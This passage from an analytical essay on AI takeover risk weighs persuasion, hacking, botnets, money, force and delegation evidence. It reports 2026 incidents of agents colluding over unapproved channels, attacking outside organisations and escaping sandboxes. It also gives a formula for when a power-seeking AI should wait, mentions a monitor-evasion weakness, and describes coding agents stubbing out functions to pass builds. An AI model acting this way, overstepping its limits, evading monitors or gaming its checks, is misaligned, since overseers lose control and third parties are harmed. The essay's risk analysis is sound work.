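| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place, but the AI still led them by 4.1 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive each of 275 people was in the first two experiments, and none exceeded the AI's average.

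The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limited AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. This is good evidence that speed gives an AI an advantage over people, but not that the AI understands people better than a skilled human does.

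In the fourth experiment, an AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. By then, the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, and so was any effect on a new decision about donating.

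These participants had agreed to take part for money and risked very little by changing their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act *against their own interests*. Giving a charity a few pence of an unexpected bonus hardly goes against a person's interests, so the experiments didn't test that prediction. They also didn't test whether an AI could talk an engineer into handing over a password, which is closer to what a takeover would require.

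Suppose an AI that wants passwords contacts 10,000 employees and one in a thousand helps it. It would then have about ten helpers, who need to stay persuaded for only a few minutes. But if one in a hundred reports the approach, there will also be about a hundred reports. Mass persuasion of this kind works best where nobody collects the reports or acts on them. Persuading a few well-chosen people would attract less attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention one worrying group, the people whose job is to check the AI itself.

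### Hacking

Hacking is the most direct way around Patel's point about authority because it needs nobody's consent. AISI measures this ability by building simulated company networks and telling a model to take control of them without human help. One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model became the first to complete it in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Both networks were easy targets in that nobody was defending them and models were not penalised for setting off alarms.

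AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

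Twelve successes in twelve attempts could still come from a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent, since such a model would manage a perfect record about one time in twenty. The bigger uncertainty is how the result carries over to real networks:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, which the public versions have.
- A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login details, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.
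- Automatic protection was running on the machines, but there was no security team to notice an attack and respond.
- The network was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, as most companies do.

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advised AISI on the network, says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he says Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The test may therefore exaggerate the danger to a bank whose staff watch its systems all night and understate the danger to a small firm with old software.

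Defenders can use the same models to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Barak and Edelman hope that AI will make formal verification much more common, which would also protect against human criminals. But defenders still have to install the repairs, and an AI attacker gains most after someone finds a weakness and before everyone has fixed it. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours instead of days.

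### Taking over the internet

Dario Amodei has made the boldest recent claim about hacking. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) reported his warning that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm that could take over the entire internet.

Amodei's own wording is more conditional. He imagines a swarm with about the same faults in its goals as the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but with greater abilities. He calls it "my worry" that in 6 to 12 months (by some time in 2027) such a swarm could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers controlled together. He doesn't predict that a swarm will do this, and he gives no probability. His reasons are that agents with such faults have already carried out an attack and that AI is improving faster than before.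 Neither reason explains how a swarm would spread from one company's servers to the rest of the internet.

He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and would grow if AI became more powerful without better safeguards. A loss of that size would be one of the costliest disasters in history, but less than 1 per cent of what the world produces in a year. Botnets have also been large before without giving anyone much power. The Conficker worm hijacked millions of computers from 2008 onwards, and its makers never did much with them.

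An AI could do more with a botnet than the Conficker worm's makers did, by using the machines to gather secrets, impersonate people and hide copies of itself. Most of the machines could not run a leading model, which needs specialised chips with very fast connections. Owners can disconnect or wipe infected machines, but this would be harder if hospitals and power companies needed the same machines to operate. Controlling the internet would put an AI in a strong position to attempt a takeover, but people would still control everything the internet doesn't reach.

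### Money

An AI could earn or steal money and use it to rent computers and pay people who would never knowingly help it.

The evidence on whether AI can earn money is thin and mostly old. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text. It started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800, partly because staff talked it into giving discounts and stocking metal cubes, which it sold at a loss. Newer Claude models took over the business later that year and mostly stopped losing money. The shop was an unusual test of business ability because its customers enjoyed teasing Claude, and AI has improved a great deal since. Still, the experiment illustrates that people can exploit an AI that trades with them.

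Stealing can bring in far more money. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. A thousandth of that sum would pay for nearly 9,000 attempts like GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy, at $168 each, if a seller of computing power agreed to run them.

North Korea's example also suggests that stolen money may bring little power. The country has an army, nuclear weapons and some of the world's most successful thieves, but it still can't buy most of what it wants because other countries refuse to sell. Money is useful only while sellers accept it and courts enforce contracts. An AI with a hidden fortune would be in a similar position once anyone discovered that the money belonged to it. Before then, the larger its purchases, the more people would ask who was paying. A company run openly by an AI with the owners' approval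 would not face this problem, but people would have chosen to give the AI that power.

### Physical force

People can unplug a computer, so an AI that wanted to stop them would eventually need a way to act in the physical world. It might do this by giving people instructions. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes an AI that can do anything a person can do from behind a computer, including giving people directions, ordering materials and directing experiments. Many employers never meet their staff, so an AI could build up a workforce in the same way.

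People willing to assemble equipment for a stranger may still refuse to shoot at soldiers for one. Armed groups usually hold together through loyalty, fear or shared beliefs, and leaders have inspired all of these from a distance. An AI might too, but no experiment comes close to testing this. Most of the effect in the persuasion results had faded within months, which gives little reason to expect lasting devotion.

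Machines could replace human helpers, but there are currently too few of the right kind. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, compared with well over three billion human workers. Most of these robots are arms fixed to a factory floor that repeat one task and stop when a part jams. Armed drones are more mobile, but they need people to arm, charge and repair them. An AI that hijacked a fleet of drones might win a battle but lack the people to prepare them for another.

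Hijacking existing weapons would be much quicker than building new ones. Armed forces know this and keep their most dangerous systems off the public internet, with people in the chain of command. Governments will decide how long to keep those people there.

### Whether destroying is easier than controlling

A common reply to all these obstacles is that an AI wouldn't need to control people if it could destroy them. Destruction is often easier. Builders take years to finish a power station that a fire can ruin in a night. Defenders also have to stop every attack, while an attacker has to succeed only once. If each of 50 independent attempts has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

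1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Destruction is easy, which is a strong reason to fear a catastrophe but a weaker reason to expect a takeover. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people, yet the kingdoms and the Church survived. If an attack left many people alive, they would have good reason to unite against the attacker. An attacker could gain control through destruction only by killing nearly everyone or doing so much damage that nobody could organise resistance.

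An AI could also try to rule by threatening destruction. Nuclear weapons have worked well for deterring attacks but badly for making other countries obey. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union failed to subdue Afghanistan, although their opponents had no nuclear weapons. An AI's threats might work better because it has no cities to bomb in return. But making threats would reveal the AI, and its opponents could then look for the computers it runs on.

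Destruction on the largest scale may also be harder than the argument assumes. Writers on the subject worry most about biological weapons, because a disease can spread without further effort from the attacker. Making such a weapon takes practical laboratory skill as well as knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt tasks representing stages of laboratory work with viruses. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

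People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a considerable benefit.

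The trial is evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn almost anyone into a capable biologist, but it is much weaker evidence about takeover. Today's models are better, and an AI looking for help could deceive or hire people with years of training instead of beginners. Hong and colleagues also tested how much AI helps a person who is in charge of the work. They didn't study an AI that directs the work itself and has several laboratories each do a harmless-looking part.

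### Why an AI might have to wait

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running. Its data centres need electricity, and power grids need people to balance supply, deliver fuel and repair lines after storms. Its chips would also wear out. If a tenth failed every year and nobody made more, 59 per cent would be left after five years and 35 per cent after ten. Making more requires factories that rely on thousands of suppliers, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips.

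The reasoning that gives an AI a motive to gain power also gives it a motive to keep people alive and working until it can replace them. An AI indifferent to its own survival wouldn't have this reason to wait, but instrumental convergence implies that few AIs would be indifferent.

Waiting has a cost, because people might discover the AI's intentions in the meantime. Suppose an attempt now would succeed with probability p and an attempt in n years would succeed with probability q. If people have a chance r each year of discovering the AI and stopping it, waiting is the better choice when

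q(1 − r)ⁿ > p

Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of taking power if it tries now and a 60 per cent chance if it tries in five years. If the risk of being stopped while it waits is 5 per cent a year, waiting gives it a 46 per cent chance overall, so it should wait. If the risk is 40 per cent a year, waiting gives it less than a 5 per cent chance, so it does better to try at once. The two options are equal when the risk is about 30 per cent a year. Good monitoring could therefore provoke an earlier attempt, but that attempt would be much more likely to fail, and people would learn a great deal from it.

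An AI's developer may also replace it long before five years have passed, since leading models now keep their lead for only months. If its successor will have different goals, the AI can't wait for a better opportunity and must choose between a weak attempt and none. It could wait safely only if it expected later models to share its goals or had hidden a copy of itself somewhere. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, does both before it acts. Developers who could prevent both would remove most of the benefit of waiting.

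AI's need for human workers protects people only as long as it lasts, and it may end without any AI plotting against them. Companies already want to run power stations and factories with almost no staff, to save on wages. If they succeed, they will have built the machinery that an AI would otherwise have had to acquire in secret.

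## Whether people will give AI systems free rein

Companies now routinely decide how much an AI may do without approval, and sceptics expect them to decide carefully. If an unreliable system deletes a customer database or pays the wrong supplier, its owner bears the loss. Owners therefore have good reason to test a system before they trust it, limit what it can access and keep serious decisions for people. On this view, companies don't need persuading to use the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor list.

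Those who expect people to give AI systems free rein usually argue that waiting for human approval slows work down. If an AI takes one minute over each step and then waits nine minutes for someone to approve it, a competitor that skips the approvals will finish ten times as fast. People also trust a system more with each success, so a manager who has approved a thousand correct payments will see little point in reading the next one.

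Both arguments are only about the autonomy that people grant to an AI. If the system can take more without permission, even an owner who grants very little is at risk, so proof that companies are cautious would not be enough to show that AI will stay under control.

### When checking is worth the cost

Suppose a human check costs c in time and delay, a mistake costs the owner L, and the person checking catches a share s of the mistakes. Checking saves more than it costs as long as the AI's chance of making a mistake is above

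c / (s × L)

If a check costs £2 and catches half of all mistakes, and each mistake would lose the owner £1,000, checking saves money only while the AI gets more than 0.4 per cent of decisions wrong. If each mistake would lose £10 million, checking saves money until the AI makes fewer than one mistake in 2.5 million decisions. An owner who thinks only about money will therefore stop checking routine decisions early and serious ones very late. This means the sceptics are right about serious decisions but wrong about nearly all others.

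A good record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If an AI has made n decisions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95 per cent confidence). It would take 750 faultless payments to justify dropping the £2 check in the first example, and 7.5 million in the second. Even then, the calculation assumes that the AI behaves the same way in large matters as in small ones, which would not be true of an AI planning Bostrom's treacherous turn.

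Another gap in the sceptics' argument is that owners count only their own losses. If nine-tenths of the damage from a mistake falls on other people, the owner will stop checking the AI's work when its error rate is still ten times the rate at which checking stops being worthwhile for society as a whole.

Trading firms have already stopped asking people to approve each order, because competitors' computers could trade in a fraction of a second. In 2012, faulty software cost one firm, Knight Capital, about $440 million in 45 minutes, and a competitor soon bought the company. Even so, traders relied on automatic limits rather than going back to approving orders by hand.

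Driverless taxis are a better example for the sceptics. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and General Motors gave up on the business the following year. Its rival Waymo kept expanding, so the company that lost the regulators' trust also lost out to its competitor. But Waymo expanded by getting permission to run more cars with nobody at the wheel, so caution can be the quickest way for a company to give its AI systems a great deal of autonomy.

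### How much people let agents do

The best evidence on delegation to AI comes from programming, where agents are most common. Anthropic reports that the proportion of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people supervised Claude Code, its coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked permission before each action unless the user turned the requests off. People who had used it fewer than 50 times turned them off completely in about 20 per cent of sessions, and this rose to more than 40 per cent by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They still supervised it, but had moved from approving every step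 to intervening when something looked wrong.

This fits the claim that trust grows with success, although people who trusted Claude from the start may also have been more likely to reach 750 sessions. Claude's median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes by January, up from less than 25 minutes in the autumn. That figure rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests that people were gradually letting Claude do more of what it could already do.

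Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person seemed to be involved in 73 per cent of them. Only 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible, such as an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions, and Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so 73 per cent is an upper limit. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67 per cent on complex ones. One might expect the opposite if owners kept approval for the work that most needed it, though a complex task isn't always an important one.

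Claude Code's default has since changed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August a separate automated check would review each action on most individual and team plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. On 22 October Anthropic said the same arrangement would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week.

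The company's justification is that human approval had become a formality. Users approved 97 per cent of requests, but that many may have been harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the organisers replaced one request partway through a coding session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

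The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users might do better, but even users twice as attentive would miss most of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also benefits commercially if Claude stops less often. Poor attention makes it more tempting to stop checking. In the £1,000 example above, a reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of mistakes instead of half raises the break-even error rate from 0.4 to about 1.5 per cent.

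Auto mode moves much of the supervision of Claude from people to software. This probably protects better against blunders, but it is less clear how well the software would stop a capable agent that was deliberately trying to get past it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Supervising the process instead of the steps

An owner can also let an AI work alone for days and check the result at the end. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using Claude in May 2026 to translate Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. The original had 535,496 lines. He set up about 50 automated workflows, which ran over 11 days with as many as 64 copies of Claude working at once. Two further copies reviewed each change and were told to assume it was wrong.

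Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the output. When something went wrong, he usually corrected the instructions rather than the code. At first the copies undid one another's work, so he banned the commands that caused it. When he asked them to make the program compile, they replaced faulty functions with empty ones, which met the request without solving the problem. He merged the new version himself after it passed every test on six platforms and he checked that the tests were really running. It caused 19 known faults in things that had worked before, and his team has fixed all of them.

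The translation added just over a million lines. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 70 working weeks to read it all. Sumner read a lot of it, but his confidence came mainly from tests that made over a million separate checks. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a model the company had not yet released. His account therefore describes what an expert can delegate in excellent conditions, with a clear definition of success, a person ready to intervene, and more automatic checks than most businesses have on whether they are doing the right thing.

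A study of an ordinary company shows how supervision can weaken without anyone deciding to give it up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They succeeded in the tenth month, when the company labelled about 90 per cent of code changes as AI-written.

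| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Changes that an automated reviewer checked | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of changes had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. People reviewed more changes than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32 / 11). This looks more like a shortage of time than growing trust in AI. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as the others.

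The company did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes, so the loss of human review caused no obvious drop in quality. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses security incidents and hard-to-maintain code. It would also be a poor guide to the risk of a rare but disastrous mistake.

The same trend appears in AI developers' public projects, but it is less certain there. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The review rate for changes with signs of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. In the most automated group, which the paper calls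 "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

Companies seem to delegate much less outside programming. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling AI agents, meaning it had moved beyond trials, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. No more than 12 per cent of respondents said agents had reached this stage in any one business function, such as IT or human resources.

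The survey did not measure how often agents work unsupervised, and a company can use agents widely while still checking everything they do. It does offer some evidence on competition. About 6 per cent of respondents attributed at least 5 per cent of their organisation's operating profit to AI and described its value as significant. In most business functions, their organisations were more than three times as likely as the rest to be scaling agents. Delegation may have made them more profitable, or well-run companies may be better at both making a profit and using agents. They were also much more likely to guard against unauthorised actions by AI, so the companies that gain the most from agents aren't necessarily the least careful with them.

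### Autonomy that AI took in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began with an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. The company had permitted its agents to attack the test's targets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which was not part of the test. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

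The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. The break-in was at Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI supervised its agents. The argument that owners will be careful because they bear the losses is weakest in cases like this, where the harm falls on another company.

Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed something similar. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three of its models had broken into three real organisations during hacking tests, with the earliest breach in April. A harmful program from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The models had instructions to hack something, and some may not have known that their targets were real. Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly, so it gave the models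 part of this autonomy by accident. It responded by halting outside hacking tests and pausing its riskier training for several weeks.

In September OpenAI disclosed that agents had probed US government websites, and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* says they did so in "unexpected ways". The same month, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped the affected training run and then paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. "Unauthorised activity" could cover anything from a harmless request to a serious break-in, so the number is better evidence of how often agents act without authorisation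 than of how much damage they do.

The UK's AI Security Institute has tried to measure how often AI models go beyond their assignments. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes runs in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. An early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count completed attacks, so the newer model may have been more willing to attack, better at succeeding, or both.

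### From overstepping to takeover

The attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample to the claim that an AI "will only do what it is allowed", whether that means the AI will respect its limits or that barriers will stop it if it doesn't. The agents went beyond their assignment, and the barriers between them and the outside world failed.

Carelessness, which Newport would blame for the failure of the barriers, is only part of the explanation. Configuration errors did contribute to these incidents, but a careful company can install every available security update and still be exposed to a flaw that nobody has discovered. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* includes a company statement that the agents found previously unknown flaws in software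 OpenAI used, and that these flaws and some configuration errors let them escape and reach the live internet. However, OpenAI had asked these agents to look for a way out, and it repaired the flaws before it resumed training.

None of this shows that AI could take over. A takeover has to be irreversible, and in the cases described here people regained control within days or weeks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a narrow aim connected with their test, and OpenAI, which was running them, could stop the test and switch them off. A system attempting a takeover would have to keep running after its owner wanted it to stop, avoid discovery for much longer and gain power over people who were resisting. The incidents are evidence that AI can take the first of many steps towards a takeover, and that a large group of agents can cooperate to take it.

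They are also only the incidents that people have found. If monitoring catches 90 per cent of unauthorised activity, it misses one case for every nine it catches, and the missed cases will tend to be those the agents hid best. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to the Straits Times, OpenAI says it has repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. There may still be routes that are harder to exploit, and these matter more as agents become more capable.

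### Pauses and withheld releases

Competition does not always defeat caution, since OpenAI, a leading developer, has twice paused work voluntarily. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its *sandbox*, a sealed environment for running software. That pause lasted two weeks, though OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The second pause, in September, was broader and covered training, evaluation and any use of its most capable models with tools.

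The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began. By then it had blocked their internet access, repaired the flaws that its agents had found and improved its systems for monitoring models and shutting them down. OpenAI announced this on 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders did not know that training had restarted.

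These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the competition argument. If OpenAI's nearest rival was three months behind, losing 25 days of training would use up more than a quarter of the lead. The loss was probably smaller, because other work continued and Anthropic was slowing parts of its own research around the same time. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, what to repair and when it was safe to start again. Some safety problems could take two years to fix, and a company that would accept a delay of 11 days might not accept one that long.

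OpenAI has also withheld a model. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Sceptics would expect this, since few customers would pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, so customers did not wait long for a replacement.

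Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers GPT-6 Astra's full hacking capabilities. But OpenAI plans to widen access, and a rival may soon offer similar capabilities with fewer restrictions.

Withholding a model or limiting access to it mainly protects the public from misuse by customers. It does much less to stop an AI from acting without permission inside the company that built it. Developers have to run a model before they can know whether it is safe to release, and they often test it with its safeguards switched off to find out what it can do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not reach it through a customer's account. The most capable models are therefore likely to be least predictable during the months when only a few companies have them, and in that period security and monitoring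 matter more than the terms of customer access.

### Laws that require human oversight

A law could remove much of the competitive pressure by making every company keep people in charge. The most detailed attempt is the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. Under the Act, they should also be aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

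These duties were due to apply to many systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them six days before that date. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and machinery. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, the systems in use by then will be far more capable than today's.

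An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, has since 2018 restricted fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. In many of the cases where it allows such decisions, the person affected can ask for a human to review them. This protects someone who is refused a loan by a bank's software, but it doesn't address an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems.

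The AI Act has a similar gap. It exempts systems used only for military purposes, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market. Its human oversight requirement would therefore not have covered OpenAI's internal hacking test, even if it had been in force in July. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this is a political commitment and no treaty requires it.

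Even where a law applies, it can more easily require a person to be present than make them pay attention. Anthropic argues that governments should not require people to approve every action an AI system takes, because this would slow the work down without necessarily making it safer. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the experiment with paid testers supports it. Every action in that experiment needed a person's approval, and nearly nine in ten testers still let the dangerous command through. A rule requiring tests of whether overseers can spot and stop a harmful action would be harder to write and enforce, but it would come much closer to the oversight that sceptics assume owners will provide anyway.

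## What superintelligence would cost to build and run

Cost can restrain even a company that ignores laws or skips its managers' approval, because it can't train a model on chips it can't afford. Some costs are falling fast and others are rising fast, so whether cost would stop anyone from building a superintelligence depends on the cost in question.

Developers pay for experiments that show which methods work, for the *final training run* that produces the model they release, and for inference whenever anyone uses it. Most of this money goes to renting chips. A cloud company often buys the chips, houses them and supplies them with power, then recovers this spending through the rent. Adding the price of data centres to the developers' bills would therefore count much of the same spending twice.

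### Training runs and experiments

People who quote the cost of training a model usually mean the final run. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates that this took 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and lasted 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour for each chip. Values near the middle of those ranges give

60,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $346 million

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. The final training runs of all the models it released took 9.6 per cent of that. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and other development work.

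The $5 billion total depends on a guess about OpenAI's accounting. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI had spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research spending $2 billion. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and final runs would be 8 per cent of it. If it hadn't spread the cost at all, final runs would be 12 per cent of the total, which is still a small minority.

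Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final training runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. Their share of the computing was probably larger than their share of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a company that already knows could build the same model for much less. Denain and Wu therefore expected developers behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their money on final training runs. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. MiniMax may also have saved money by learning from a rival's model, since Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. A second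 superintelligence might cost less to build than the first, whose developer would have to pay for all the exploration.

### Running the finished model

Anthropic spent less on inference than on research and training in 2025. Epoch AI, using press reports of the company's projections, puts inference at $2.7 billion and research and training at $4.1 billion, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as it spent on everything in 2025. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its budget for the year before.

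The cost of a single job varies just as widely. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, found that a basic run of GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 a task, while one of GLM, a model family from Z.ai, cost 5.5 cents. Dividing the work among several agents multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the type of model. A customer who uses the best model and a team of agents can therefore pay several hundred times as much as one who uses a single cheap agent, though the cheap agent may do worse work.

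### Chips, memory and electricity

The largest cloud companies made $156.1 billion of capital investments in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). At that rate, they would invest over $620 billion in a year, and Epoch projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. In June, Epoch AI calculated that combined investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash their businesses bring in by the third quarter. After that, they would have to use savings, borrow or raise money from shareholders.

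A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If everything had to be replaced after five years, the upfront cost would average $7.6 billion a year, more than eight times the operating cost. Electricity is only part of the operating cost, so it is a modest share of total spending, but a developer who can't get enough of it in one place can't use the chips. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, and another two years of growth at that rate would take it to about 18 gigawatts.

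Memory is a tighter limit than it used to be. An AI chip constantly fetches the model's numbers from memory, and ordinary memory is too slow for this. It needs *high-bandwidth memory*, which now makes up 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI found that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the world's supply by value in 2025. A newcomer would therefore have to outbid them or wait for new factories.

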